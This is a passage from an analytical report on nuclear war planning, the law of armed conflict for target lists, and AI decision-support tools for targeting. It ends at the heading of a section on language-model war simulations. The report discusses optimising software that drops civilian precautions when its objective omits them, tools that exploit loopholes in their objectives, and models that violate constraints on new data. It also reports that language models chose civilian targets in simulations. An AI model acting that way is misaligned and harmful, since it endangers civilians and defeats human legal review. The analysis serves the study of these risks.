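By November 1969 the Navy wanted the Omaha staff to begin work on a separate plan for China, and the Joint Staff agreed that one was needed. The Air Force also agreed, but its officers recommended sending the Navy's proposal back for more detailed guidance. None of the services opposed a China option in principle, but after three years planners still had no order to write one.

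This option would have made it easier both to attack China and to spare the Soviet Union. Whether it counts as restraint depends on the war, because in a conflict with China alone, the Soviet Union would not have been involved.

### From 1974 to the end of the Cold War

According to the National Security Archive, President Nixon was aghast when he learned the size of the SIOP options, and wanted choices that fell short of destroying whole countries. In January 1974 he signed a directive calling for limited nuclear options. James Schlesinger, his defence secretary, announced the policy and issued more detailed instructions that spring. A revised plan followed in January 1976.

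Supporters hoped that a president who could order a small strike would have a chance to stop the war afterwards. Critics feared that smaller strikes would make nuclear use more tempting, which was much the same problem as with Kaysen's plan. The largest options stayed in the SIOP. Burr dates the first fundamental change in the structure of its attack options to the late 1970s, more than fifteen years after Shoup's memorandum.

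The deepest cuts seem to have come around the end of the Cold War. From 1989 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, backed a review of the plan by Franklin Miller, a civilian Pentagon official. Participants later said that Miller's team got detailed access that Strategic Air Command had long denied to civilians, and found many weapons aimed at the same small areas. General Lee Butler, who took over the command in 1991, said he went through some 12,500 targets one by one and eliminated most of them.

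Those accounts are recollections, and the government has not released the plans that could confirm the numbers. The Warsaw Pact was also breaking up, which removed the reason for attacking much of Eastern Europe. Planners would probably have dropped some of the targets even without a review.

### What reviewers needed

The table compares the reviewers by what they could see, who helped them, what they could order and how much time they had.

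| Reviewer | Access to the plan | Technical help | Authority | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson, 1945 | The target list | Little needed for one city | Could refuse a target | About two months | Kyoto removed |
| Shoup, 1961 | Briefings and planning papers | Small Marine role in nuclear planning | One vote among the chiefs | Wrote after approval | No change to SIOP-62 |
| Kistiakowsky, 1960 | Study visit to Omaha | Two specialists | Could inspect, not order changes | Last weeks of a presidency | Report left to successors |
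| Kaysen, 1961 | Joint Chiefs' papers | No planning staff | None | A few weeks | No option in Kennedy's briefing |
| McNamara, 1961–62 | Briefings, then parts of the finished plan | Joint Staff and Omaha planners | Could order new guidance | Eighteen months | Five options and country withholds |
| Miller and Butler, 1989–91 | Reportedly target by target | Their own staffs | Cheney's backing; Butler's command | About two years | Most targets reportedly removed |

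The people who changed a plan, unlike those who only criticised it, had the authority to order changes. Kistiakowsky understood the overkill as well as anyone in government, but he couldn't order the staff to reduce it. McNamara could, and the planners produced withholds that they had previously called risky and confusing.

Officials who had authority over the plan but lacked detailed access to it left most of it unchanged. McNamara changed the choices offered to the president, but the staff in Omaha kept deciding how many weapons each target needed. Miller and Butler apparently changed more because they examined individual targets and the rules for assigning weapons.

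A reviewer of a plan drafted with AI would need the same access to targets and rules that Kistiakowsky had. If software can produce a plan in an afternoon, the reviewer may get less time than the few weeks he had.

### Who restrained whom over Taiwan

During the Taiwan crises of the 1950s, the president mostly restrained his generals. In September 1954, after China began shelling Quemoy, a small island held by Taiwan, most of the Joint Chiefs favoured defending the offshore islands even if that meant bombing the mainland. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, disagreed. Eisenhower declined to commit to the majority's plan.

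Eisenhower was not always cautious in public. In March 1955 he said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. But when China shelled Quemoy again in 1958, he kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself and had commanders prepare to fight with conventional weapons first. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had told officials that American forces would need small atomic bombs against nearby Chinese airfields.

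The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history (2000) describes the American responses to threats against the islands as "relatively low-key". Historians long paid little attention to the plans behind these responses. In *Targeting China*, Jones noted that few had studied American nuclear planning against China between the Korean War and the SIOP.

Ridgway's dissent may have helped by showing Eisenhower that military opinion was divided. Ridgway gave it openly to the president, who could accept or reject it, and nobody had to go around the chain of command.

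### Schlesinger and Milley

In August 1974, as Nixon was about to resign over Watergate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check any unusual order from the White House with him first. Newspapers reported this within weeks, and Schlesinger later confirmed the substance of the reports. In some accounts, officers could also check with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. No written instruction has been found, so it is unclear exactly which orders Schlesinger meant.

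On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd supporting President Trump stormed the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gathered senior officers from the Pentagon's command centre and went over the procedure for launching nuclear weapons. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa revealed the meeting that September in their book *Peril*, and wrote that he told the officers to make sure he was involved. Milley also telephoned his Chinese counterpart that day, as he had once in October 2020, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack.

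Milley told a Senate committee on 28 September 2021 that he had coordinated the calls with civilian defence officials and that intelligence had shown the Chinese feared an attack. He said he had never tried to put himself in the chain of command, and that the meeting was meant to remind everyone of the existing procedure, in which the chairman takes part as an adviser.

His critics said that a chairman has no authority to command forces, and that officers who heard him might have waited for his agreement before carrying out a valid order. Some Republican senators called for his dismissal. Schlesinger had a somewhat stronger legal position because the defence secretary is in the ordinary chain of command. However, a president doesn't need the secretary's consent to launch nuclear weapons.

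Much depends on what either man would have done if an order had come. Joining the call and giving advice would have been consultation, but blocking a lawful order would have meant taking a decision that belongs to the president, regardless of that president's state of mind. Officers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, but they can't veto a lawful order because they think it unwise.

Neither Nixon nor Trump gave a launch order, so nobody knows whether these arrangements would have stopped one. Milley faced political consequences. In January 2025 President Biden pardoned him before any prosecution, and about a week later the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew Milley's security detail and asked the Pentagon's inspector general to review his conduct.

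There is a good case for what Schlesinger and Milley did if the alternative was an unstable president acting alone within minutes. But such private arrangements are hard for outsiders to inspect, and they depend on the judgment of whoever holds the post. In 1954 and 1958, senior officers were more willing than Eisenhower to use force against China. If they had been in the habit of working around a president they thought mistaken, they might have undermined his restraint.

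## Legal texts: what the law requires of target lists, nuclear plans and AI tools

An officer can object to a target on legal grounds without relying on a private arrangement like Schlesinger's or Milley's, because the law of armed conflict applies to the president, the planners and the crews. Most of its requirements for target lists are in four articles of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I.

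### The four articles and who must follow them

Article 48 makes distinction the basic rule, which the parties to a war must follow at all times.

Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians as such. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include using a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit, launching an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, and bombing a city as if it were one target when the military objectives in it are clearly separate. Nuclear planners come close to this last kind of attack when they use a single aim point to cover several installations spread across a town.

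Article 52 defines a military objective and sets a rule for doubtful cases. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using a house or a school for military purposes must presume that the enemy is not.

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to verify targets, limit civilian harm and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. These precautionary duties start at the planning stage, so they apply to an officer who asks a program for a list of targets.

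More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). They include Britain, France, Russia and China. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify.

States outside the treaty must still follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe and accept as binding. According to the papers Hayes published, lawyers at US Strategic Command accept that the ban on attacking civilians and the definition of a military objective are customary law. They reject some other provisions, including article 56, which gives special protection to dams and nuclear power stations.

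The same lawyers say the negotiators never meant the protocol's rules to cover nuclear weapons. Britain and France took a similar view of its new rules when they joined. But this view affects only the rules the protocol created, since the older customary rules apply to every weapon. Boothby (2019), in *Law, Targeting and Nuclear Operations*, likewise concludes that the principle of distinction governs nuclear attacks, although the details differ between parties and non-parties to the protocol.

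### Countries outside the war

A nuclear attack on an uninvolved country would break the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, whatever the target. It would also violate the law of neutrality, which protects states outside a war. Under a 1907 Hague convention, neutral territory is "inviolable".

Both rules were in force when the Omaha staff put Chinese cities into SIOP-62. China would have lost its neutrality if it had entered the war as a Soviet ally, but its civilians would have kept their civilian status. If China had stayed out, it is hard to see any lawful basis for attacking it.

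Neutrality also affects the route to the target. A 2005 guide for Strategic Command's lawyers said that long-range missiles need no permission to pass over other countries because they travel through space. Bombers and cruise missiles do need permission, and flying them over a country without it violates that country's sovereignty.

The law on fallout is less settled. The Pacific state of Nauru argued in the 1990s that neutrality forbids damage to a neutral country from a weapon used elsewhere. The United States replied that neutrality rules out invasion and bombardment but does not guarantee a neutral country immunity from the side effects of a war. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, confirmed that neutrality, "whatever its content", applies to nuclear weapons, but it did not resolve this disagreement.

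Even on the American view, planners must count the expected harm to civilians in neighbouring countries. Article 51 does not limit its protection to the enemy's civilians, so a casualty estimate that covers only the target country would understate the harm planners have to weigh.

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also ratified a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against the members of Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone, though several attached conditions. In 1995 they gave similar assurances to the treaty's non-nuclear members, and all but China made an exception for a state that attacks alongside a nuclear power. A planning tool could not infer these promises from a target's military value, so someone would have to enter them as constraints.

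### The question the court left open

At the UN General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice (1996) considered whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Its advisory opinion carries great authority but does not bind states. The court found no treaty or custom that banned nuclear weapons as such, and then examined whether anyone could use them without breaking the general rules of war.

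Russia, Britain and the United States told the court that those rules applied. Britain argued that some attacks could comply, such as the use of a low-yield weapon against warships on the high seas or troops in a thinly populated area. Other states replied that no nuclear attack could spare civilians, because nobody can contain the blast, heat and radiation.

The judges accepted neither position. They noted that no state had specified the circumstances that would justify a limited attack, or addressed whether such an attack would escalate into all-out nuclear war. But they did not have enough evidence to conclude that every use would be unlawful, although nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the law's requirements.

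The judges concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but could not decide whether it would be lawful for a state in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. The vote on the paragraph containing these findings was seven to seven, and the president of the court broke the tie. *A non liquet on nuclear weapons* (1997) criticised the judges for avoiding the application of humanitarian principles. A *non liquet* is a court's finding that the law gives no clear answer.

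The judges were probably unsure whether a nuclear attack in such extreme circumstances could comply with humanitarian law. Some people instead read the exception as permission to break the rules of war in order to survive. That reading would undo the basic principle that those rules apply equally to attacker and defender. It also fits badly with another paragraph of the opinion, in which the judges unanimously required any use of nuclear weapons to comply with humanitarian law. Neither reading supports a strike on an uninvolved country, since a state that has stayed out of the war is not threatening anyone's survival.

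### The American commitment of 2013

On 19 June 2013 the Obama administration announced new guidance on the use of nuclear weapons. According to its public summary, every nuclear plan had to respect the basic principles of the law of war. Plans would apply distinction and proportionality and try to minimise collateral damage, and the United States would "not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects".

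*The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* (Sagan and Weiner, 2021) argues that these principles, if properly applied, could profoundly affect American nuclear doctrine. The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague*, however, found that the guidance mostly reaffirmed decades-old principles of nuclear planning.

The legal position also partly predated 2013. In October 1995, Strategic Command's chief lawyer told its senior staff that it was "flatly wrong" to think the law did not apply to nuclear operations. The government first publicly applied the commitment to every plan in 2013.

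The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment, as CSIS's *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* notes. The review also added the aim of ending a nuclear war at the lowest possible level of damage. A new employment report went to Congress in December 2020, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). That report and President Biden's 2024 revision may not have kept the 2013 wording, but dropping it would not change customary law.

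### Reprisals and cities

A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Article 51 forbids reprisals against civilians. The United States has long objected that the ban removes a deterrent to atrocities, and Britain and France reserved some freedom from it when they joined the protocol.

Sagan and Weiner argue that the United States may not deliberately attack civilians even in reprisal, contrary to what they see implied in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. In either case, a reprisal must be aimed at the state that broke the law. The Furtherance instructions of 1964 required retaliation against China even if China had not attacked, and in that case the retaliation could not have qualified as a reprisal.

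A bigger practical problem is that military targets are often in cities. The SIOP-64 study measured success partly by the death of 30 percent of the urban population. A plan with that goal would plainly violate distinction. If planners instead aim at a railway yard and a headquarters in the same city, and the same people die, the question is whether the attack violates proportionality. A defence of American practice published in Arms Control Wonk in 2016 held that proportionality "does not rule out significant or even massive use of force" when the military need is great enough. But a committee of lawyers concluded in a report published by the New York County Lawyers Association (NYCLA) that any use of nuclear weapons is unlawful under rules that the United States itself accepts.

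The law therefore gives planners a strong incentive to describe their targets in military terms. A reviewer has to check whether the description is true and whether anyone weighed the deaths, because planners may change the label without moving the aim points.

The description of a lawful target is particularly easy to stretch when the target is economic. Some Pentagon legal handbooks treated facilities as lawful targets even if their only help to the enemy's forces was the tax they paid. A 2015 Strategic Command paper called this controversial and said that such facilities were normally civilian.

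### Three hundred civilians and a warship

Britain's warship example, with some invented details, shows why proportionality cannot be reduced to a ratio. Suppose a low-yield weapon would sink one missile-armed warship, and fallout would kill 300 civilians on an island downwind. The sailors are combatants, so their deaths do not count as civilian harm. The ratio is 300 civilian deaths to one warship, whatever the circumstances.

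| Circumstances | Likely legal result |
|---|---|
| The ship is about to fire on a large city and nothing else can stop it | Arguably proportionate |
| The ship is disabled and months away from repair | Very probably excessive |
| The ship is about to fire, but a torpedo would sink it without harming civilians | Unlawful, because a safer weapon is available |
| The ship is about to fire and the island is neutral | Arguably proportionate, with an unresolved dispute over neutrality |

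With the torpedo available, the nuclear attack is unlawful even if 300 deaths would not be excessive. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, explains that attackers must take steps to reduce civilian harm whether or not that harm would be disproportionate.

Different risks can also produce the same figure of 300. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the wind shifts and fallout kills 3,000 people, and otherwise nobody dies. The average is 0.1 × 3,000, or 300 again. Article 51 refers to harm that "may be expected" but does not require commanders to use the average. A commander could reasonably accept one of these risks and reject the other.

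Lawyers also disagree about the threshold. An American Joint Staff review of the protocol proposed treating civilian losses as excessive only when they were "tantamount to the total disregard" for civilian safety. Even the attack on the disabled ship might pass that test.

A program can estimate the deaths and compare them with a number for the ship's military value. But someone has to supply that number, and it may be out of date an hour later. The SIOP-62 staff assigned points to every installation before anyone knew what war they would be fighting.

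### Does the weapons review cover targeting software?

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited". Lawyers carry out this review in peacetime, long before anyone proposes a particular strike.

Few governments seem to conduct legal reviews of their weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty countries known to do so. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that article 36 is customary law. Israel recommends reviews but has not called them a duty under customary law.

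A decision-support system is not itself a weapon, so the dispute is over whether it counts as a "means of warfare". Buchan uses a common definition of that term, which covers equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon. Under this definition, software that helps people find targets needs a review even if a person makes the final decision, but a navigation program does not.

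The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, takes a similar view in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. It says states must review decision-support systems that form part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. It wants reviewers to consider how people behave with these tools, including their tendency to trust the output too much. It recommends reviewing other systems that inform decisions to use force, at least as good practice.

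American policy is narrower. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation limited a weapon system to the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage. A program that only produces a list of targets would fall outside that definition, even if the list determined what crews bombed.

The Netherlands and Switzerland would include a targeting sensor bought as a critical component of a missile system. Their approach is broader than the army's definition, but it is still tied to a particular weapon. Software that supplies targets to aircraft, artillery and ships might not count as an integral part of any of them.

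The ICRC's reading fits the purpose of article 36 better, since a faulty target list can cause as much unlawful harm as a faulty missile. But that reading does not bind the United States, so the review of American tools depends on what the Pentagon requires.

Software also changes after its review. The ICRC wants a new review whenever a tool is put to a new use or modified in a way that alters its function or effects. Buchan would require one only for a material change and rejects continuous review. If engineers retrain a model every month, someone has to decide which versions have changed enough to need a new review.

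Passing the review would not make any particular strike lawful. For example, an ordinary rifle would pass, but a soldier could still use it to murder a prisoner.

### The lawyer's advice and the duty to refuse

Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. A checklist that Strategic Command's lawyers attached to a memorandum in 2000 illustrates this work. Before the commander decides, the lawyer asks whether the target is lawful, whether destroying it is necessary, which weapon is appropriate and whether the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

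For an economic target, the 2015 paper also required intelligence on who owned the facility, how it was connected to military operations and what damage the attack would do to civilians. It warned against basing the analysis on speculation.

The 1995 memorandum told Strategic Command's staff that they could not leave legality to the president. The command wrote the nuclear options, so it remained responsible for making them lawful. The memorandum also argued that lawful plans strengthen deterrence, because crews who trust a plan are more likely to carry it out.

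The memorandum cited the Nuremberg trials and the case of William Calley, an American lieutenant convicted of murdering Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, to explain why soldiers must refuse a clearly unlawful order. Obeying orders is no defence for killing people who are obviously civilians. In November 2017 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said that if a president gave an illegal nuclear order, he would tell the president it was illegal and the two would then look for lawful options.

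This duty works best when the crime is obvious from the order itself. Anyone can see that an order to kill the inhabitants of a village is unlawful. An order to strike a set of coordinates may be just as unlawful, but a crew that does not know what is there has no reason to refuse it. An operator is in much the same position if software has labelled a clinic as a command post.

### When the lawyer sees only the package

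Lawyers usually work from a package containing the proposed target, the reason for attacking it, the weapon and the estimate of civilian harm. They can check whether the conclusion follows from those facts, but they need the underlying images, reports and other data to check the facts themselves.

Suppose a program mistakes an apartment building with 42 civilian residents for a barracks, and its target package lists 40 fighters and two civilians. A lawyer reviewing the package will find that a barracks is a military objective, and that two civilian deaths are not excessive for an attack on 40 fighters. The program's mistake therefore undermines both legal safeguards, distinction and proportionality.

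The lawyer also cannot apply the article 57 rule on choosing between targets if the package contains only one target. The program may have found another barracks with no homes nearby but ranked it lower because it was farther from the aircraft.

Access to the data would help, but it would not always be enough. Buchan notes that developers cannot always explain why a modern AI system produced a particular result, and that an enemy can disguise objects to fool it. He suggests that reviewers restrict such systems to predictable settings or require direct human control, and reject them if those limits are inadequate.

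The Pentagon holds that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN, May 2026). If it was, the commander may have broken no law, even if all the victims were civilians.

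The ICRC says a person who attacks solely on the basis of a system's output is acting as a "rubber stamp", and that people must assess the lawfulness of an attack from all the information reasonably available. Some lawyers disagree that a person must make this assessment. They read article 57 as requiring a certain analysis, which a machine might one day do as well.

The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was said to be using AI in the Iran war even to evaluate whether its targeting was legal. Such a check would not guard against a mislabelled building if it used the same data as the program that proposed the strike.

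## Theory: how a planning tool could come to propose unlawful strikes

A planning tool could propose an unlawful strike without anyone asking for one. One hypothesis is that AI decision-support systems will tend to propose harmful plans unless someone prevents this. The rival hypothesis is that they will reduce civilian harm, because they can check more information than a human staff can.

### The case for each hypothesis

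To spare civilians, an attacker usually has to give up some military advantage, for example by using a smaller bomb, waiting until the street is empty or abandoning a target. Software that ranks plans searches for the one that scores highest on the measures its makers chose. If those measures leave out civilian deaths, the software will drop a precaution whenever doing so raises the score, and the better it is at searching, the more precautions it will find to drop. On this view, such software proposes harmful plans by default, and people have to prevent the harm again for every new tool and every new war.

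The case for using AI to reduce civilian harm starts from mistakes people already make. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on studies by CNA, an American research organisation, of about 2,000 incidents. About half the time, US forces in Afghanistan had attacked civilians they mistook for fighters, although they had assumed that civilians died because they were near a valid target. When civilians died near a real target, the attackers had usually not expected it. Some of these civilians had walked into the area after the collateral damage estimate, and others were inside buildings where nobody had seen them. Militaries did not use the results of actual strikes to correct their estimating models.

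Software could help with several of these problems. Lewis and Ilachinski propose tools that warn of people entering the target area and compare the images used for an estimate with newer ones. Other tools could detect that a drone has started following the wrong car, or detect a red cross that the crew missed. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm and concludes that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggests that large AI models could find places where civilians gather, and cites the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul as a failure of human judgment.

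A tool could also delay or prevent an attack. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates an officer and an AI system assessing an attack on an air defence network that might also cut civilian fibre connections. The attack's proportionality score was positive for only 44 percent of the planning window, so it failed the legal test and they had to delay, abort or plan again. The result depends on numbers chosen for the simulation, but it illustrates how such a check could work.

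Both hypotheses could be true of the same software. The harm-reduction case gives strong reasons to think AI could reduce harm, but weaker reasons to think armed forces will buy it for that purpose. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and called the remaining problem "a matter of will".

### When the objective leaves civilians out

Planners have long used mathematics to match weapons to targets. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out the standard problem. With one type of weapon, it is to maximise

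expected damage = Σ aᵢ × [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^xᵢ]

Here aᵢ is the value of target *i*, pᵢ is the chance that one weapon destroys it, and xᵢ is the number of weapons sent at it. The only limit is the stock of weapons. Norkin also gives versions that subtract the cost of the weapons or require a near-certain hit on particular targets. None has a term for people nearby, and all take the list of targets as given.

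That omission is reasonable in Norkin's setting, which includes defending power plants and similar sites against air attack. It is dangerous if someone uses the same formula to plan the bombing of a city.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and software whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the software settles on a final state, everything left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If any omitted thing were above that level, the software could still raise its score by taking a little more from it.

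The theorem applies only where there is a trade-off, and striking a radar on an empty hilltop can earn a lot of points without endangering anyone. The theorem also assumes that the software keeps optimising until it can gain nothing more, but a staff tool may compare only six plans. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by including everything that matters in the objective, or by revising the objective as the situation changes.

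Omissions from an AI system's objective are not always careless. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI objectives with commercial contracts, which rarely cover every eventuality because writing and enforcing a complete one costs too much. Contracts may also have gaps because one party wants them. In targeting, an engineer may omit civilian harm from the objective because it is hard to measure, or a commander may prefer a tool that does not flag it.

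*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that reward outcomes from those that reward actions. A tool scored on targets destroyed may find methods its designers never considered. A tool trained to copy experienced officers will mostly reproduce their habits, including the bad ones. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed outcome tends to cause catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe.

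They also point out that most known cases of software exploiting a loophole in its objective were harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective. Current targeting tools are far from the extreme case in their proof, and a person can reject a bad plan. But designers can fix the objective only if someone notices that the plans are bad.

### Two plans and the price of a death

Suppose a tool must choose between two plans. All the figures in this example are invented. Plan A has a military value of 100 and would kill an expected 400 civilians. Plan B has a value of 85 and would kill 20. The tool calculates

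score = military value − weight × expected civilian deaths

Plan A is worth 15 points more than the other plan and would kill 380 more people, so the two tie when each death has a weight of 15 ÷ 380, or about 0.04 points.

| Weight per death | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85 | A |
| 0.03 | 88 | 84.4 | A |
| 0.04 | 84 | 84.2 | B |
| 0.10 | 60 | 83 | B |

With no weight on deaths, the tool recommends plan A, which kills 380 more people for 15 more points of military value. A small weight changes the recommendation, which supports the view that designers can fix this fault easily. But the recommendation also depends on the military values entered. If an officer raises plan A's value from 100 to 120, the weight needed to reject it rises from 0.04 to 0.09.

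A weight of 0.04 also implies that 25 civilian deaths cancel out one point of military value. No rule of proportionality contains that figure, and a commander who sees only the final scores may not know that anyone chose it. Even plan B may be unlawful if a third plan would achieve much the same military result with no civilian deaths.

### Why an uninvolved country needs a prohibition

A designer could treat an attack on an uninvolved country in the same way, by deducting points for it. Suppose the deduction is 50. A plan worth 160 points that bombs air bases in a neutral country would then score 110 and beat plan A. A deduction of 1,000 would rule the plan out, but not on a scale where targets are worth thousands. SIOP-62, the example of this failure in a plan made by humans, had about five million points on its target list.

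The law does not allow an attacker to bomb a neutral city, however large the military gain. The software should therefore remove targets in neutral countries before it ranks the rest, so that their military value cannot affect the ranking.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about training AI models. A penalty sets how heavily violations count against the model's other goals, but not how much violation will occur. Someone can lower the penalty, and so relax the requirement, in what looks like routine tuning. If the requirement is instead a stated limit, others can check whether the system meets it, and relaxing it is a visible change.

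They accept that penalties suit preferences that may give way to other goals, and avoiding civilian harm near a lawful target is partly a preference of that kind. Suppose a commander replaces the weight in the example with a ceiling of 100 deaths, and the tool finds plan C, with a value of 88 and exactly 100 expected deaths. The ceiling rules out A, so the tool recommends C, which is expected to kill 80 more people than B for three more points of value. No weight would have ranked C first. A ceiling alone can become an allowance, so someone still has to compare the plans it permits.

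A prohibition on striking uninvolved countries does not stop fallout from crossing their borders, so fallout needs a separate rule. If one of these countries enters the war, someone with the authority must lift the prohibition for that country. Listing the countries that forces may attack is safer than listing those they may not, because a country left out by mistake then stays off the target list.

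A prohibition written in a language model's instructions is weak because the model may not always follow it. Ramirez and colleagues warn that even a model that meets a constraint during training may violate it on new data. A separate program should check the coordinates of every proposed target.

### A target set drawn too widely

Software can also search for targets among too many people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tool screens one million adults, of whom 20,000 are combatants. It flags 95 percent of the combatants (its sensitivity) and clears 99 percent of the civilians (its specificity).

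| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 28,800 people flagged, 9,800 are civilians, so 34 percent of the flags are wrong. Yet the tool classifies almost 99 percent of the population correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure.

The error comes mainly from the size of the civilian population. If analysts used the same tool only in a district with 100,000 adults, 10,000 of them combatants, it would flag 9,500 combatants and 900 civilians, so about 9 percent of the flags would be wrong. If they searched the original million when only 5,000 were combatants, about 68 percent would be wrong. A second source of evidence would help if its mistakes were independent of the tool's.

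This arithmetic assumes that the tool's criteria for identifying targets are correct. If they define combatants too broadly, the first row of the table could include civilians and count them as successes. The tool could also mistake ordinary behaviour for a sign of an attack. An article in Just Security, an online law and security journal, describes strikes on two civilian cars, at least one by an Israeli missile, after the occupants had loaded jugs of water. The article raises the possibility that software had matched the loading to a pattern for car bombs, but says it is impossible to know.

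### Old data and permissive limits

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that could support either hypothesis. Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, built the tool to search the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always searches the no-strike list, which can be out of date. Users can add newer sources, such as phone locations or photographs from aid groups, and can choose to have AI look for civilians moving through the area.

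The user also chooses the search radius, the additional data and the number of checks. The tool could find a clinic that the staff had missed if the user chose a wide radius and recent images, but it could clear the same strike if the user chose a narrow radius and an old list, and that result might make officers more confident. People can also ignore a good warning. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), commanders reportedly ignored one about outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

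Commanders also choose how many civilian deaths they will accept. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Israel's army reportedly raised its limit from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. The army says its decisions comply with the law. Defense One (2024) concludes that AI meant to prevent civilian harm is "only as good as the human-specified parameters guiding it".

A limit on deaths per strike does not cap the total. If commanders accept up to five deaths per strike and order 20 strikes a day, they have accepted up to 100 deaths a day. If software lets them order 200 strikes a day, the same limit allows up to 1,000.

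Much therefore depends on how commanders use the time that software saves. David Deptula, a retired American general, told the magazine that planners fighting ISIS in Syria in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target. Faster checks could shorten that wait without making the review less careful. But Deptula doubts that such tools would suit a war with China, in which forces might attack thousands of targets a day. A Pentagon official told the magazine that using speed as an advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians".

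### A short menu

Some tools only describe the battlefield, while others propose what to do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) argues that tools that propose actions reshape the decision itself, and in its simulations language models chose some civilian targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) adds that people may accept a tool's recommendations too readily because of how the tool presents them.

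Suppose a tool generates 50 plans and shows the commander the three with the highest military value. If those three are small variations on plan A, with values of 100, 99 and 98, the commander won't see plan B, which the tool also generated and valued at 85. A better rule would require the menu to include the plan that achieves the commander's aim with the fewest expected civilian deaths. That would also help a lawyer apply the article 57 duty to choose whichever of two similar targets would endanger civilians less.

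### What tests could find

Just Security argues that evaluators should test a targeting tool's ability to identify civilians and protected infrastructure, as well as its technical accuracy. Evaluators could also compare the tool's plans with those of a human staff given the same data and time, since the two hypotheses predict different results for that comparison.

| Test | If tools tend towards harm | If tools reduce harm |
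|---|---|---|
| Request plans without mentioning civilians or neutral countries | More strikes on protected places and uninvolved countries than in the staff's plans | Plans at least as careful as the staff's |
| Omit a clinic from the no-strike list but show it in recent images | The tool clears the strike | The tool finds the clinic more often than analysts do |
| Raise the permitted number of deaths | Expected deaths rise towards the new limit | Deaths barely change where safer plans exist |
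| Let the tool search for longer | Military value and deaths both rise | The tool finds equally effective plans with fewer deaths |

A tool might fail the first test but pass the second, in which case it would be good at finding civilians but would still need instructions to spare them.

Evaluators would also have to count total civilian deaths. Suppose better checks cut the average from two civilian deaths per strike to one, while faster planning raises the number of strikes from 100 to 300. Total civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 300, and evaluators who tested only individual plans would miss the increase.

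## Simulation experiments: what language models choose to attack

Armed forces rarely let outsiders test their targeting software, so researchers have instead put commercial language models, the software behind chatbots, in charge of fictional countries at war and recorded what the models attack. Several of these experiments in effect test the models' default choices, because the researchers ask for decisions without setting legal limits. Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark focuses on the choice of targets.

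### Ninety simulated air wars

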